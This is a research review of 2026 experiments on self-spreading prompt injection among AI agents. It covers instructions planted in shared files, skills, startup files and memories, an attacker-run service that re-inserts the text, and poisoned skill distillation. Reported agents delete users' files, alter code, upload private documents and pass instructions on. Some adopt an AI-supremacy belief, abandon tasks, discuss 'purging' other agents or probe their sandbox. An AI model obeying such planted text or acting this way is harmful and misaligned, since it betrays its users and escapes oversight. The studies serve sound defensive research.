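OpenAI responded by adding self-copying to the goals its automated attacker pursues during the training of future models. It expects those models to resist self-copying injections better because they will have been trained against them. OpenAI runs its experiments with attacker models in its most protected research clusters, according to Antipov (2026) in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*.

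OpenAI's training had already made ordinary prompt injection much less reliable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, hidden instructions in e-mails, web pages and other material succeeded in only 3 to 4 per cent of the company's tests of its three GPT-5.6 models (2.94 per cent for the model called Luna). But these rates are averages over many different attacks, and a real attacker can discard the failures and send only the text that works best.

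### Private assistants that share only files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which Luna was one of the targets. Its set-up resembles the case of Ana and Ben. The team built 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 people, and ran each one for 10 to 20 rounds. Every person had an OpenClaw assistant with a private folder and a private memory file. The assistants read, wrote and edited files when their users asked. They could not message each other, so an instruction could reach a new assistant only in a file that people exchanged.

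In each run the team planted an instruction in a single file. Its aim could be as harmless as preferring a brand of soft drink or as serious as repeatedly running software that the attacker chose. The team called an assistant "goal-infected" if the aim remained in its memory, and "fully infected" if enough of the instruction also remained to spread it further. A language model applied both labels, counting paraphrases as matches, and a manual check of the labels found no errors.

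The paper counts the planted file infecting an assistant as hop 1, so a chain that reaches hop 4 has passed between assistants three times. The hop figures in this table use the looser test of whether the aim had reached an assistant's memory.

| Model | Goal-infected assistants | Fully infected assistants | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
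| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

Luna's 80 per cent at hop 1 is far higher than the 2.94 per cent in OpenAI's tests, probably mostly because the team selected wording that worked on Luna. For each model, the team had an AI agent search until it found wording that worked, then tested that wording, unchanged, on people, files and aims not used in the search. The search took 4,002 trial runs and about $199 in model fees for Luna, and 109 runs and $1.71 for GPT-OSS-120B.

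The team concludes that a more robust model makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. The results with Luna support this, since the success rate stayed near zero for about 1,500 runs before it rose, but Luna is only one case. The team also tried Grok 4.6 but stopped after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. The team did not test the strongest assistants available at the time.

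The aim was lost mostly when assistants wrote new files. After reading an infected file, clean assistants running Luna took up the aim 69 per cent of the time, and those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so every time. Once the text was in memory, there was no measurable loss over 15 rounds. Infected assistants running GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated the aim in about 85 per cent of the files they wrote, and those running the other two models did so about half as often.

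The team summarised how long chains last in a simple formula:

S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹

S(h) is the share of runs that reach hop h, and p is the chance that a chain continues for one more hop. For Luna, p was 0.71, so the number of surviving chains halves about every two hops. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, p was 0.98. In 65 of that model's 69 runs with an infection, the chain was still going when the simulation stopped. The estimate includes a correction for this, but it mainly shows that the experiment was too short to see those chains end.

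The averages in the table come mostly from harmless aims and false beliefs. The team reran the same settings with aims that would damage security, such as weakening a safeguard or falsifying a record. Luna's figure fell from 80 to 56 per cent for hop 1 and from 24 to 8 per cent for hop 4. The other models' chains also became shorter. However, the share of fully infected assistants rose from 73 to 80 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and from 71 to 89 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so evidently those two models were no less likely to keep an instruction because it was harmful. These increases are in the paper's own results, although *Share-Borne AI Virus* states that no measure rose for any model.

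### Larger groups and files that stay in circulation

The highest figures in the paper come from three larger settings, each with 30 people, up to 60 rounds and three planted files. The aim reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants when they ran on Luna, 77 to 97 per cent with Kimi-K2.6, and 90 to 100 per cent with the other two models. The longest chains reached hop 8, which means seven passes from one assistant to another. The paper is inconsistent about which models produced chains this long. It lists a chain of eight for Luna and at most seven for Kimi-K2.6, but elsewhere traces a chain of eight through a Kimi-K2.6 run.

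These percentages are not a forecast for a real office of 30 people. Each model had only one run in each setting. The team also arranged the exchange of files so that outbreaks would "neither die out nor saturate trivially", and the instruction could reach each assistant through two to six separate files. The simulated users followed a schedule written in advance, so none of them could notice an odd passage and delete it, as Ana might have.

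In the larger runs, slightly more than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. Early in these runs, each infected assistant infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average.

A single file could lead to most of a run's infections. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a document written in round 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 rounds. Those 14 and the assistants they infected in turn made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted file never took up its instruction, but the file stayed in use and three later readers did. Of that run's 28 infections, 25 followed from those three readers.

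Wiping an assistant's memory after an outbreak removes the instruction only until the assistant opens another infected file. Anyone cleaning up also has to find the infected files, and should start with the most widely read ones.

### What the outside service contributed

All of these results come from a version of the attack that relied on a web service run by the attacker. The planted text told the assistant to send every document it wrote to this service, which inserted a new, complete copy of the instruction and sent the document back. The assistant then saved the returned version, and its user passed it on.

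The team chose this design to counter drift, which otherwise builds up with every saved memory and every new document. With the service, an assistant had to remember only the aim and a short reminder to carry it forward and use the service. Any damage to the rest of the text disappeared at the next upload.

The team argues that this still counts as self-replication, even though the attacker's computer makes the copies, because the assistants did the essential part. In the logs, an assistant saved the aim and the reminder to its memory and later, on an unrelated task, wrote both into a new document before it contacted the service. It then checked the returned file against its memory and accepted it. Only the planted text contained instructions to do any of this, and an assistant that forgot the reminder never contacted the service.

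The model started every copy, without automatic storage of the kind that helped Morris II. But the service removed errors that would otherwise have built up, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The eight-hop chains are therefore good evidence that assistants keep following such an instruction, but they show much less about how well an assistant can preserve one unaided.

The team tested that separately, with a prompt-only version that used no service. It ran this version twice in each of 30 settings, using only the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The planted file fully infected at least one assistant in 38 per cent of runs, and it fully infected 21 per cent of all assistants. The instruction reached hop 2 in 30 per cent of runs, hop 3 in 12 per cent and hop 4 in 5 per cent.

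Assistants hindered the attacker more by leaving the instruction out than by rewording it. When the instruction did reach a new document, at least 72 per cent of the copies were word for word. Assistants that had the text in memory omitted it from 32 per cent of their documents at the first hop and from about 65 per cent at the next two, although the later figures rest on very few documents. The setting also mattered, with half of the runs in healthcare administration reaching hop 2, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of those about social gatherings and personal tasks. The team attributes this difference to structured briefings having a natural place for an extra block of rules, which conversational tasks lack.

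These figures are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. A modest search for better wording had not improved on the team's original version, but a longer search might, as it did for Luna.

### Blocking uploads and screening memories

The assistants needed outbound access to reach the service. OpenClaw's web tool, which was on by default, blocked private and internal addresses but had no list of approved public ones. An owner could add such a list, or the software could ask for confirmation before it sends a file to a new destination. Either measure would disable the main version of the attack and prevent the theft that accompanied it, in which 96 to 100 per cent of infected assistants uploaded at least one of their users' documents.

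Blocking uploads would not remove the instruction from the files and memories that already held it, and people would keep exchanging those files. The best available evidence is the prompt-only test, which suggests that the instruction would still spread, but with fewer infections and shorter chains. This evidence is imperfect because the team used a different model and different wording for that test and did not run its four main models with the service cut off. An attack that never contacts an outside server is also harder to spot in network traffic.

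The team tested one safeguard that applies to both versions, a check on each assistant's memories before the software saves them. OpenClaw's default set-up in the experiment saved every memory the model generated. The team used an inexpensive commercial classifier to check lists of memories for signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 infected lists and none of 104 lists of ordinary facts about a user.

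However, the classifier also flagged all 24 lists to which the team had added memories of real user instructions, such as a wish to confirm the total before every order. The team then had it check instead whether any instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to 4 out of 24, and the classifier still caught every infected list from the main attack.

The classifier often missed planted false beliefs that came without an instruction, but those do not spread by themselves. More seriously, nobody had searched for wording that would get past the classifier, the way the team had searched for wording that worked on Luna. Lee and Tiwari's special symbol also had a perfect record until they attacked it directly.

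## Experiments in which agents write the instruction into their own files and skills

The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept the planted instruction in their memory notes. In other experiments, agents wrote planted instructions into their startup files or skills.

An agent can acquire a planted procedure in three ways. It can install a skill somebody else wrote and carry out the setup steps. It can copy text from a message, a web page or an example. Or it can distil its own procedure from records of past work, some of which an attacker has contaminated. Installing and copying keep most of the attacker's wording, while distilling replaces it with the model's own.

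### A worm for unmodified OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues tested installing and copying. They first posted their study in March 2026, calling the attack ClawWorm, and later renamed it AgentWorm. They ran several copies of OpenClaw on one machine without changing its code or default settings. Each copy had its own files and could communicate with the others only through a simulated group chat. The researchers infected one agent at the start by editing its startup file, then watched whether it could infect another.

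The infected agent used one of three routes to spread the text. On the web route it shared a link, and the target agent fetched the page and copied text from it. On the skill route it recommended a skill whose setup steps told the target to add the text to its startup file. On the direct route it sent the text in a chat message and asked the target to adopt it. Each attack also carried a test payload, the part that does the attacker's work, which collected details about the computer, wasted its processing power, or fetched further orders from a web address. Zhang and colleagues tried each of the nine combinations of route and payload 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

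The infected agent could converse for up to eight turns and had three attempts at each target. Afterwards, the researchers looked for the text in the target's startup file, restarted the target to see whether the payload ran, and made an ordinary request in a new chat to see whether the reply contained the instruction. A trial succeeded only if it passed all three checks, and 63 per cent of trials did.

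| Model | Stored the text | Ran the payload | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Most of the difference between models arose when the target had to edit its startup file. On average, 23 per cent of trials failed at this step, often because the model refused. Once the text was in the file, every model except Kimi-K2.5 passed it on at least about 97 per cent of the time, so for those models, spread depended mainly on whether they wrote the text to the file.

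Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that persistence wears down a model's defences, but the figures suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to each attempt independently, while GLM-5 usually kept refusing once it had refused. DeepSeek's first attempts succeeded 54 per cent of the time. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.46³), which is close to the 92 per cent of trials in which it stored the text. GLM-5's first attempts succeeded 48 per cent of the time, so the same calculation gives 86 per cent, but it stored the text in only 64 per cent of trials.

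The paper also concludes that success did not depend on the payload. Average success rates were roughly similar across payloads, at 57 to 69 per cent, but this was not true of every model. On the direct route, GLM-5 completed the whole cycle in 62 per cent of trials when the payload collected details about the computer, but in only 16 per cent when it fetched orders from a web address. Some models evidently consider what an instruction asks for before they adopt it.

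### Agents that spread the text without acting on it

Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on more often than it ran the attacker's command. In about 15 per cent of its trials (the difference between the last two columns of the table), the agent sent the text to others but the full cycle failed, usually because the agent had not run the command. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers".

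These carriers were possible because the stored text separately told the agent to run the payload when a session started and to include the instruction in what it sent to shared chats. Kimi often blocked the dangerous-looking command but still sent the message, which didn't look dangerous.

The 63 per cent figure therefore understates how well the instruction spread, since agents passed it on in an average of 73 per cent of trials across the five models. Carriers are also hard for their owners to notice because the owners' computers show no damage. A safeguard that stops harmful commands protects the machine it runs on but may not protect the next machine the instruction reaches.

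### How far each route carried the instruction

The skill route worked best, succeeding in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 55 per cent for the direct route and 51 per cent for the web route. It also worked on models that resisted the other routes. GLM-5 adopted and spread the text in 39 per cent of trials when a chat message dictated it, and in 90 per cent when the same change was part of a skill's setup steps. Only Kimi-K2.5 showed much resistance to the skill route, which succeeded in 53 per cent of its trials.

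Agents may follow setup steps because people expect installing software to change some settings, and models have presumably learned the same expectation. However, the paper says its scripts prepared some skill packages in advance, so the 82 per cent may reflect how readily agents follow a skill they already have more than how readily they would choose to install one.

The researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each, and all 90 still had the text in their startup files at the end. This is unsurprising, since the text had become part of the rules that each agent read about itself. The payload ran after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on the route.

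To measure longer chains, Zhang and colleagues followed 30 for each route and stopped each after five hops at most.

| Route | Average chain length | Chance of each further hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

At these rates, an instruction that had infected one agent would spread to four more in a row about 85 per cent of the time by skill (0.96⁴), 55 per cent by web page and 30 per cent by direct message. Many of the skill chains were still going when the experiment stopped them, so their full length is unknown.

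A skill package or a web page delivers the same file to every agent, so errors do not build up. On the direct route, each model had to write the text out again, and the text drifted even though the sending agent compared the recipient's copy with its own word by word and asked for corrections. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions about changing files grew vaguer. Still, three hops is a long way for an instruction that the agents copied themselves, with no attacker-run service to repair it.

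The skill and web routes have their own weakness because they depend on something the attacker has published. If ClawHub withdrew the skill, agents that already had the text would keep it, but nobody could install the package they recommended.

The conditions in these chains favoured the attacker. The agents ran on MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most compliant of the five, and no people took part in the chat. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages take up some of the model's attention and somebody may object to an odd request. The paper's projection for 40,000 agents starts from the laboratory rates.

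### The same attack on Hermes Agent

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to OpenClaw by adapting the skill route for Hermes Agent and running 20 trials with each payload, again on MiniMax-M2.5. The full cycle succeeded in 57 per cent of the 60 trials, compared with 91 per cent for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. With so few trials, the true rate for Hermes Agent could be anywhere from about 44 to 69 per cent.

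Hermes Agent scans each skill at installation, and the scanner blocked the original attack every time, so the researchers rewrote it. The agent also opens skills only on demand, which hindered the payload. Storage succeeded in 77 per cent of trials and execution in 67 per cent, while transmission reached 78 per cent. The scanner looked for dangerous commands and never flagged the request to pass the text on, which was ordinary prose.

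In the trials with the web-address payload, the paper records 15 of 20 agents passing the text on but only 14 storing it, which should be impossible if only agents that have stored the text can pass it on. The keyword check may have missed a reworded copy. A discrepancy of one trial doesn't change the result, but it shows that the measured infection rate depends on the test for infection.

Zhang and colleagues did not try the web route with Hermes Agent because their test pages were at private network addresses, which Hermes Agent does not open. This restriction would not stop it from opening an attacker's page on the public internet.

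### Chains that cross from one system to another

In May 2026, Zha and Wang tested whether an instruction can pass between agents that run on different software, as it should if the weakness belongs to the general design. They used three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C, withholding the real names while they coordinate disclosure with the developers. Each agent had its own files, and the agents shared channels on Slack or Telegram.

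Zha and Wang found 31 writable persistent carriers in the three frameworks. They sent one message in each framework from an ordinary test account. The receiving agent wrote the instruction, or something equivalent, into a carrier such as a scheduled task file. At the next scheduled run, the software loaded that file, the agent posted the instruction in the shared channel, and another agent adopted it. With no human action after the opening message, the chain infected three agents in each framework, and another chain of three crossed between frameworks even though nobody had adapted the text to each one.

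In another test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the instruction to one that could also run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's actions. An attacker who cannot reach a powerful agent directly may therefore reach it through a weaker one that it takes input from.

The evidence is thin. The paper marks each stage as achieved or not, without giving the number of trials. It reports a 100 per cent success rate on each of only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which are both small and, by late 2026, old. Zha and Wang infer from this that the weakness lies mainly in how agent software works rather than in the model. Zhang and colleagues' results count against that inference, because the same attacks on the same software succeeded between 40 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Zha and Wang have shown that such a chain can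 occur, but their results are not enough to estimate how often it would.

The same problem affects Zha and Wang's most interesting claim, that where a text enters the context determines how well the model follows it. Of the 31 carriers, 26 load into the part that holds the user's request and five into the system prompt. They report "High" compliance for the 26 and "Lower" for the five, but give no figures. They suggest that a model treats text beside the user's request as something to do now, and that it gives extra weight to the most recent text.

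If they are right, an instruction is more dangerous in a scheduled task file than in a startup file, even though Zhang and colleagues rank startup files highest in authority. The two views are compatible, because a model might accept a startup file as legitimate and still respond more promptly to a direct request. But Zhang and colleagues' 63 per cent came from startup files, so "lower" compliance can still be quite high.

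### Agents that copy a planted skill into new ones

An agent can also adopt a procedure from a skill it never uses. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, studied agents that repair software and, like Voyager, build a library of small programs. The paper calls these skills, though they are code and not text files. For each task, the model saw the five programs whose descriptions best matched it and wrote a new one for the library.

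The researchers planted eight harmful programs among 232 ordinary ones. Each contained a stand-in for malicious code, packaged to look like a required part of any tool. The stand-in could reach only a test server on the same machine. Six models, which could read the planted programs but not run them, then worked through 153 tasks. In 20 to 42 per cent of tasks, they wrote a new program that reproduced the planted pattern, and nearly all of these copies ran.

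The search returned a planted program among its five results in 78.4 per cent of tasks, regardless of the model, which did not affect the search. When a planted program appeared, the models copied its pattern between 25.9 per cent (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53.3 per cent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall copying rate, which was highest of the six models for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 41.8 per cent (0.784 × 0.533).

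Without the packaging, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code in 11.1 per cent of tasks. In a comparison run with no attack, it copied harmless helper code in 13.7 per cent. The similar rates suggest that the model tended to copy whatever code was available, and that the packaging made it much more likely to copy one block.

Wu and colleagues then removed the planted programs to test whether the copies could keep spreading without them. They ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with programs the model had just written. The share of tasks that produced an infected program rose from about 35 to 68 per cent with Qwen3-Coder-Next and rose slightly, to 29 per cent, with Gemma 4. It held steady with Devstral, halved with GPT-OSS-120B, and fell almost to zero with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

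DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been the keenest copier, so its failure needs explaining. The paper estimates the growth of an infection with the formula

ρ = c × q × φ

where c is the chance that the model copies an infected program it sees, q is the number of tasks per round in which that program comes up, and φ is the share of new programs that stay in the library. Growth requires ρ above 1. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 5.5, so infected programs should have multiplied more than fivefold in each round. Instead the infection rate fell by more than half per round.

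The error was in q, which Wu and colleagues had measured by adding one infected program at a time to the original library. In the evolving library, other programs crowded DeepSeek's infected ones out of the search results, and none appeared in the results for any of 765 later tasks. DeepSeek tended to write programs for a specific job, which suited few other tasks, while Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general ones that kept appearing. An instruction therefore spreads through a library only if models copy it and later searches return it, and a high rate of one does not make up for the absence of the other.

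Four models' infected programs did come up, and three of those models copied the instruction from them 1.34 to 1.44 times as readily as from the planted originals. Wu and colleagues do not explain why. If the pattern holds elsewhere, removing the attacker's file would leave behind copies that spread more readily than the original.

The set-up favoured copying because the model had to write a reusable program on every task, whereas OpenClaw's background review should leave most sessions without a change. The researchers had also picked tasks that suited the planted programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 41.8 per cent on those tasks and 25.8 per cent on the benchmark's full 500. The copies spread from task to task within one library, and the study did not include separate agents with their own libraries.

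### Skills distilled from contaminated experience

An agent that distils a skill reads records of earlier work and writes down what seemed to help, without needing an existing procedure to copy. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two such systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, 65 records that presented an agent's harmful actions as routine housekeeping. Another 65 records described the same kinds of action in openly malicious terms.

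SkillX wrote skills from nearly all of them. When Anything2Skill read each record as a document, it wrote skills from 27 of the disguised records and none of the open ones. Its process therefore filtered out some bad advice, but evidently based on its wording.

Distillation also made the harm harder to detect. A language model judge flagged 98.5 per cent of the disguised records as malicious, but only 11.4 per cent of the skills that SkillX wrote from them. Reassuring titles and descriptions accounted for part of the drop. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 10 per cent when it saw the complete skill and 36.7 per cent when it saw the contents without the title and description.

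Ying and colleagues also report that 80 per cent of the attacks survived the deletion of the original records, which is the obvious way to clean up. The figure comes from a small test of 25 tasks, of which ten led the software to pick a harmful skill before the deletion and eight did so afterwards. An attack counted as successful if a pattern check or the judge found a violation in the chosen skill, even if no agent carried it out. All of the work used one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash.

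A larger study, *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tests the same problem in SkillClaw. This system pools records from different users' sessions, uses them to revise its skills and sends the accepted versions to everyone. The study gave it batches of 30 records, three of them from an attacker. Across six models and four kinds of harmful behaviour, the planted behaviour appeared in the revised skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91 per cent. On Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before combining the lessons, it appeared in 369 of 600.

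One contaminated record was much less effective than three, because these systems look for recurring habits. Diluting the three records in a batch of 100 gave little protection, as the behaviour still got through in 22 of 25 trials. Chen and colleagues had switched off SkillClaw's two optional quality checks, though neither tests whether a record came from someone trustworthy.

An attacker can poison an agent's skills without writing false records. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes an attack that uses only methods that worked, arranged so that the system turns them into a general rule and leaves out the conditions under which they were safe. According to *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), an attacker can do this just by sending requests to the agent. The agent's work on those requests becomes the contaminated record, and the system then rewrites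 a harmless skill into a harmful one.

### False memories of success

Some agents store records of past tasks and look them up later, without turning them into skills. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT project, running on GPT-4o. The agent keeps records of tasks that went well and imitates them when a similar task comes up. The attacker supplied a document that looked like project documentation. The agent ran code from the document, and the code set up a memory store that mixed invented successes with harmless ones.

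On later tasks, the agent retrieved the invented records and followed their example, for instance by skipping tests. Any sufficiently similar task could trigger this without a special phrase, and the effect lasted until somebody purged the memory. But the code wrote the records directly into memory, so the agent never judged whether they were worth keeping. The study is therefore better evidence of what a contaminated memory does than of how easily an agent that chooses its own memories would acquire one.

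Srivastava and He describe an earlier attack, MINJA, that needed no document. The attacker asked the agent ordinary-looking questions that led it to save harmful records that would match later questions.

### Which procedures have spread between agents

| How the agent comes to hold the procedure | Persists in one agent | Spreads to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a skill and follows its setup steps | Yes, through five restarts | Yes, up to the five-hop limit |
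| Copies text from a message or web page | Yes, through five restarts | Yes, including between different frameworks |
| Copies code from a planted skill into its own | Yes, in three of six models after removal of the original | Not tested |
| Distils a skill from contaminated records | Yes, after deletion of the records in most of a small sample | Not tested |
| Stores an invented success | Yes, until someone purges the memory | Not tested |

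Papers disagree about which attacks count as self-propagating. Wu and colleagues include MINJA, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* groups it with attacks that show persistence but no repeated transmission. They seem to be using the term differently. Wu and colleagues mean that an attack carries over to later tasks, which MINJA does when one person plants a record and another person's question retrieves it. But both people are using the same agent, so the attack has not spread to another one.

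An outsider's text can therefore make an agent copy it into its own files and pass it to other agents, at least on a test network with default settings. None of these experiments shows an agent distilling such an instruction into a procedure in its own words and passing it to a second agent that does the same. Chen and colleagues' results make it plausible that an instruction would survive the rewording, since a planted behaviour often did when it recurred in several records. A request to hand some text to the next agent is less likely to survive, because the behaviours in their study could be mistaken for steps that helped to finish a job, and handing on text rarely helps. The most likely exceptions are routines in which repeating a block of text is part of the job, such as adding the footer to Ana's project notes.

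A distilled skill may not need to copy itself to reach many agents. When SkillClaw accepts a revised skill, it sends the skill to its users, so three contaminated records could affect all of them at once. Chen and colleagues measured only the skill's text and did not trace what happened to the skill afterwards. Such an attack would resemble the macro malware of 2014, which criminals spread by bulk email, more than the self-spreading Melissa virus. SkillClaw's own update system would take the place of the bulk email.

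## Experiments on ideas that agents are persuaded to pass on

SkillClaw would send a contaminated skill to all its users without asking their agents. An instruction can also spread without such a system if one agent persuades another to adopt it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of spread and uses the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

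The four researchers either work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or belong to its fellowship programme. The agents in their experiments exchanged ordinary messages, and a recipient could refuse, ignore or reword what it read. The researchers evolved the planted texts automatically. Some texts expressed a belief, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. Others were instructions to do something on the agent's computer.

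### Six agents on one coding project

In the first setting, six agents worked through a list of programming tasks in a shared sandbox. Each ran for 30 turns and could message the others privately. The researchers gave one agent standing instructions to hold a belief and spread it, and took away all its tools except messaging. The other five each had a memory file.

At the end of the session, the software told those five agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one more turn to write down what mattered to them. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which required clear advocacy of the belief. The researchers had also tried scoring the conversations, but agents sometimes played along in messages without adopting the idea.

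This test is better at measuring whether an agent is persuaded by an idea than whether it spreads the idea. Under the scoring rules for whale welfare, an agent that only retold the story and passed it along scored 1, so it counted as uninfected even though it could have carried the message to someone else. An agent that scored 3 might not have shared its new enthusiasm with anyone. The experiment also ended before any later session read the memory files.

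The harmless beliefs spread on every model, except that DeepSeek V3.2 never saved the one about AI welfare to memory, apparently because it was less capable. The belief in AI supremacy spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Infected agents changed what they worked on. A team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but it had no e-mail access. Gemini 3 Flash agents that had adopted the idea of AI supremacy dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos and set up scripts to keep the message in place. They also often discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined them. More dangerous behaviour was rare, and an agent started probing the network around its sandbox in only one of 20 trials.

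The belief spread well on the open network, where the first agent could message all five others. When the first agent could message only one agent, which could then message the other four, few agents adopted the belief. This middle agent lacked the first agent's standing instructions, so it would persuade others only if what it had read led it to do so. The researchers had evolved the texts on the open network, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the success on the open network came from the first agent's own messages, and so is weak evidence of how far the belief would spread without that agent.

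### A chain of agents that lose their context

In the second setting, each agent had its own sandbox, an empty memory file and a startup file containing OpenClaw's default text, which the agent could edit. Only the startup file entered the context automatically. Two agents met for ten turns each and could send each other messages. The software then wiped their contexts, leaving only their files, and any newly infected agent went on to meet clean ones.

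The researchers infected the first agent by putting the text in its startup file. At each hop they ran a fixed number of meetings, divided evenly among the agents infected so far, and recorded the share that produced a new infection. If that share is p, the text tends to multiply when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. If the share is 50 per cent, for example, each infected agent must meet more than two others.

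A language model classified the target agent as infected only if the agent's files substantially reflected the planted text and contained directions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session. This comes much closer than the coding test to measuring whether an agent has stored an instruction and will pass it on.

Four of the texts called for actions: leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly altering the programmer's saved code, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread over several hops among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Gemini 3 Flash. Infection rates dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. Agents did not always follow the text exactly, and some inspected the installation script before running it. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku and had only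 some success on Gemini.

### Which models refused

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even the first agent, which found the text in its own startup file, refused to follow it, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to. The researchers then searched for texts, including harmless ones, that would work on Sonnet specifically, and found none. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its startup file was empty. Both models treated a request to self-replicate as a reason to refuse, whatever else the text contained.

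GPT-5.4, however, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that frontier models tend to be less susceptible, with exceptions, but also that capability alone predicts resistance poorly. The second claim is safer, because resistance seems to depend on whether a model's training has taught it to distrust instructions that spread themselves, and a model can be very capable without such training.

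The comparison between models is uneven, because the researchers developed nearly all their texts on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. The rates for other models probably understate what an attacker could achieve with texts tuned to those models, which makes GPT-5.4's result more worrying. For the same reason, GPT-5.4's immunity to the idea of AI supremacy in the coding team is weaker evidence than Sonnet's resistance in the chain, which held up when the researchers searched for texts that would work on Sonnet.

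### Whether harmful content slows the spread

Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones in both settings. In the chain, for instance, belief in whale welfare and AI welfare spread on Haiku, but no harmful belief did. Yet Haiku agents passed on a text that told them to delete a user's files. Harmful content probably spreads less well when the model recognises the harm. The harm is easy to recognise in the belief in AI supremacy, which is openly hostile to people, but less so in the action texts, which presented each action as useful.

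Zhang and colleagues concluded that AgentWorm's success did not depend on its payload, but their averages hide opposite differences between models. Across the three routes, the worm's success rate against Kimi-K2.5 was 51 per cent when the payload collected details about the computer and 26 per cent when it fetched orders from a web address. Against MiniMax-M2.5, the rate was higher for the second payload, at 94 per cent compared with 84.

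The payload evidently mattered to a cautious model like Kimi, but the most compliant model was no more reluctant to accept the most open-ended payload than the others. This fits the pattern in *Mind Viruses*, where Gemini 3 Flash spread harmful beliefs that Haiku refused. All three of Zhang and colleagues' payloads attacked the owner in some way, so their experiment could not have shown whether harmful content makes an instruction spread more slowly than something harmless, like a footer in project notes.

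### Startup files and ordinary files

Most infected agents in the chain wrote the action text into their startup file, but some put it only in other files. Where they put it made a large difference at the next hop.

| Where the infected agent held the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Did not pass the text on | Passed it on, but the other agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
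| Startup file, where the researchers had put it | First agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Startup file, where the agent had written it | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent with the text in its startup file infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for an agent with the text in ordinary files. To pass on text from an ordinary file, an agent had to open the right file and then take its directions seriously, and it often did neither.

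The table shows both how often agents passed the text on and how often they infected the next agent when they did. Among agents that passed it on, about 71 per cent (55 out of 77) succeeded when the text was in their startup file, compared with about 55 per cent (17 out of 31) when it was in ordinary files. If the second group had passed it on as often as the first, they would have infected the next agent about 42 per cent of the time. Roughly two-thirds of the gap in infection rates therefore arises because more agents in the second group never raised the subject.

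However, the agents chose where to save the text. An agent that put it in a side file may already have been less persuaded, or may have saved a weaker version, and the two models may have differed in their habits. The figures therefore probably overstate the effect of location alone. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign the same text to one kind of file or the other.

The finding also may not hold for beliefs, which Papadopoulos and colleagues say can spread just as well through ordinary files. In their example, from the fourth hop, an agent running the AI-welfare text sent another agent a long document, which the recipient saved along with its own reflections. They give no rates for beliefs comparable to the 55 and 17 per cent. The difference may arise because an agent can absorb a belief from a document it happens to read, whereas a procedure has to come to its attention at the right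 moment.

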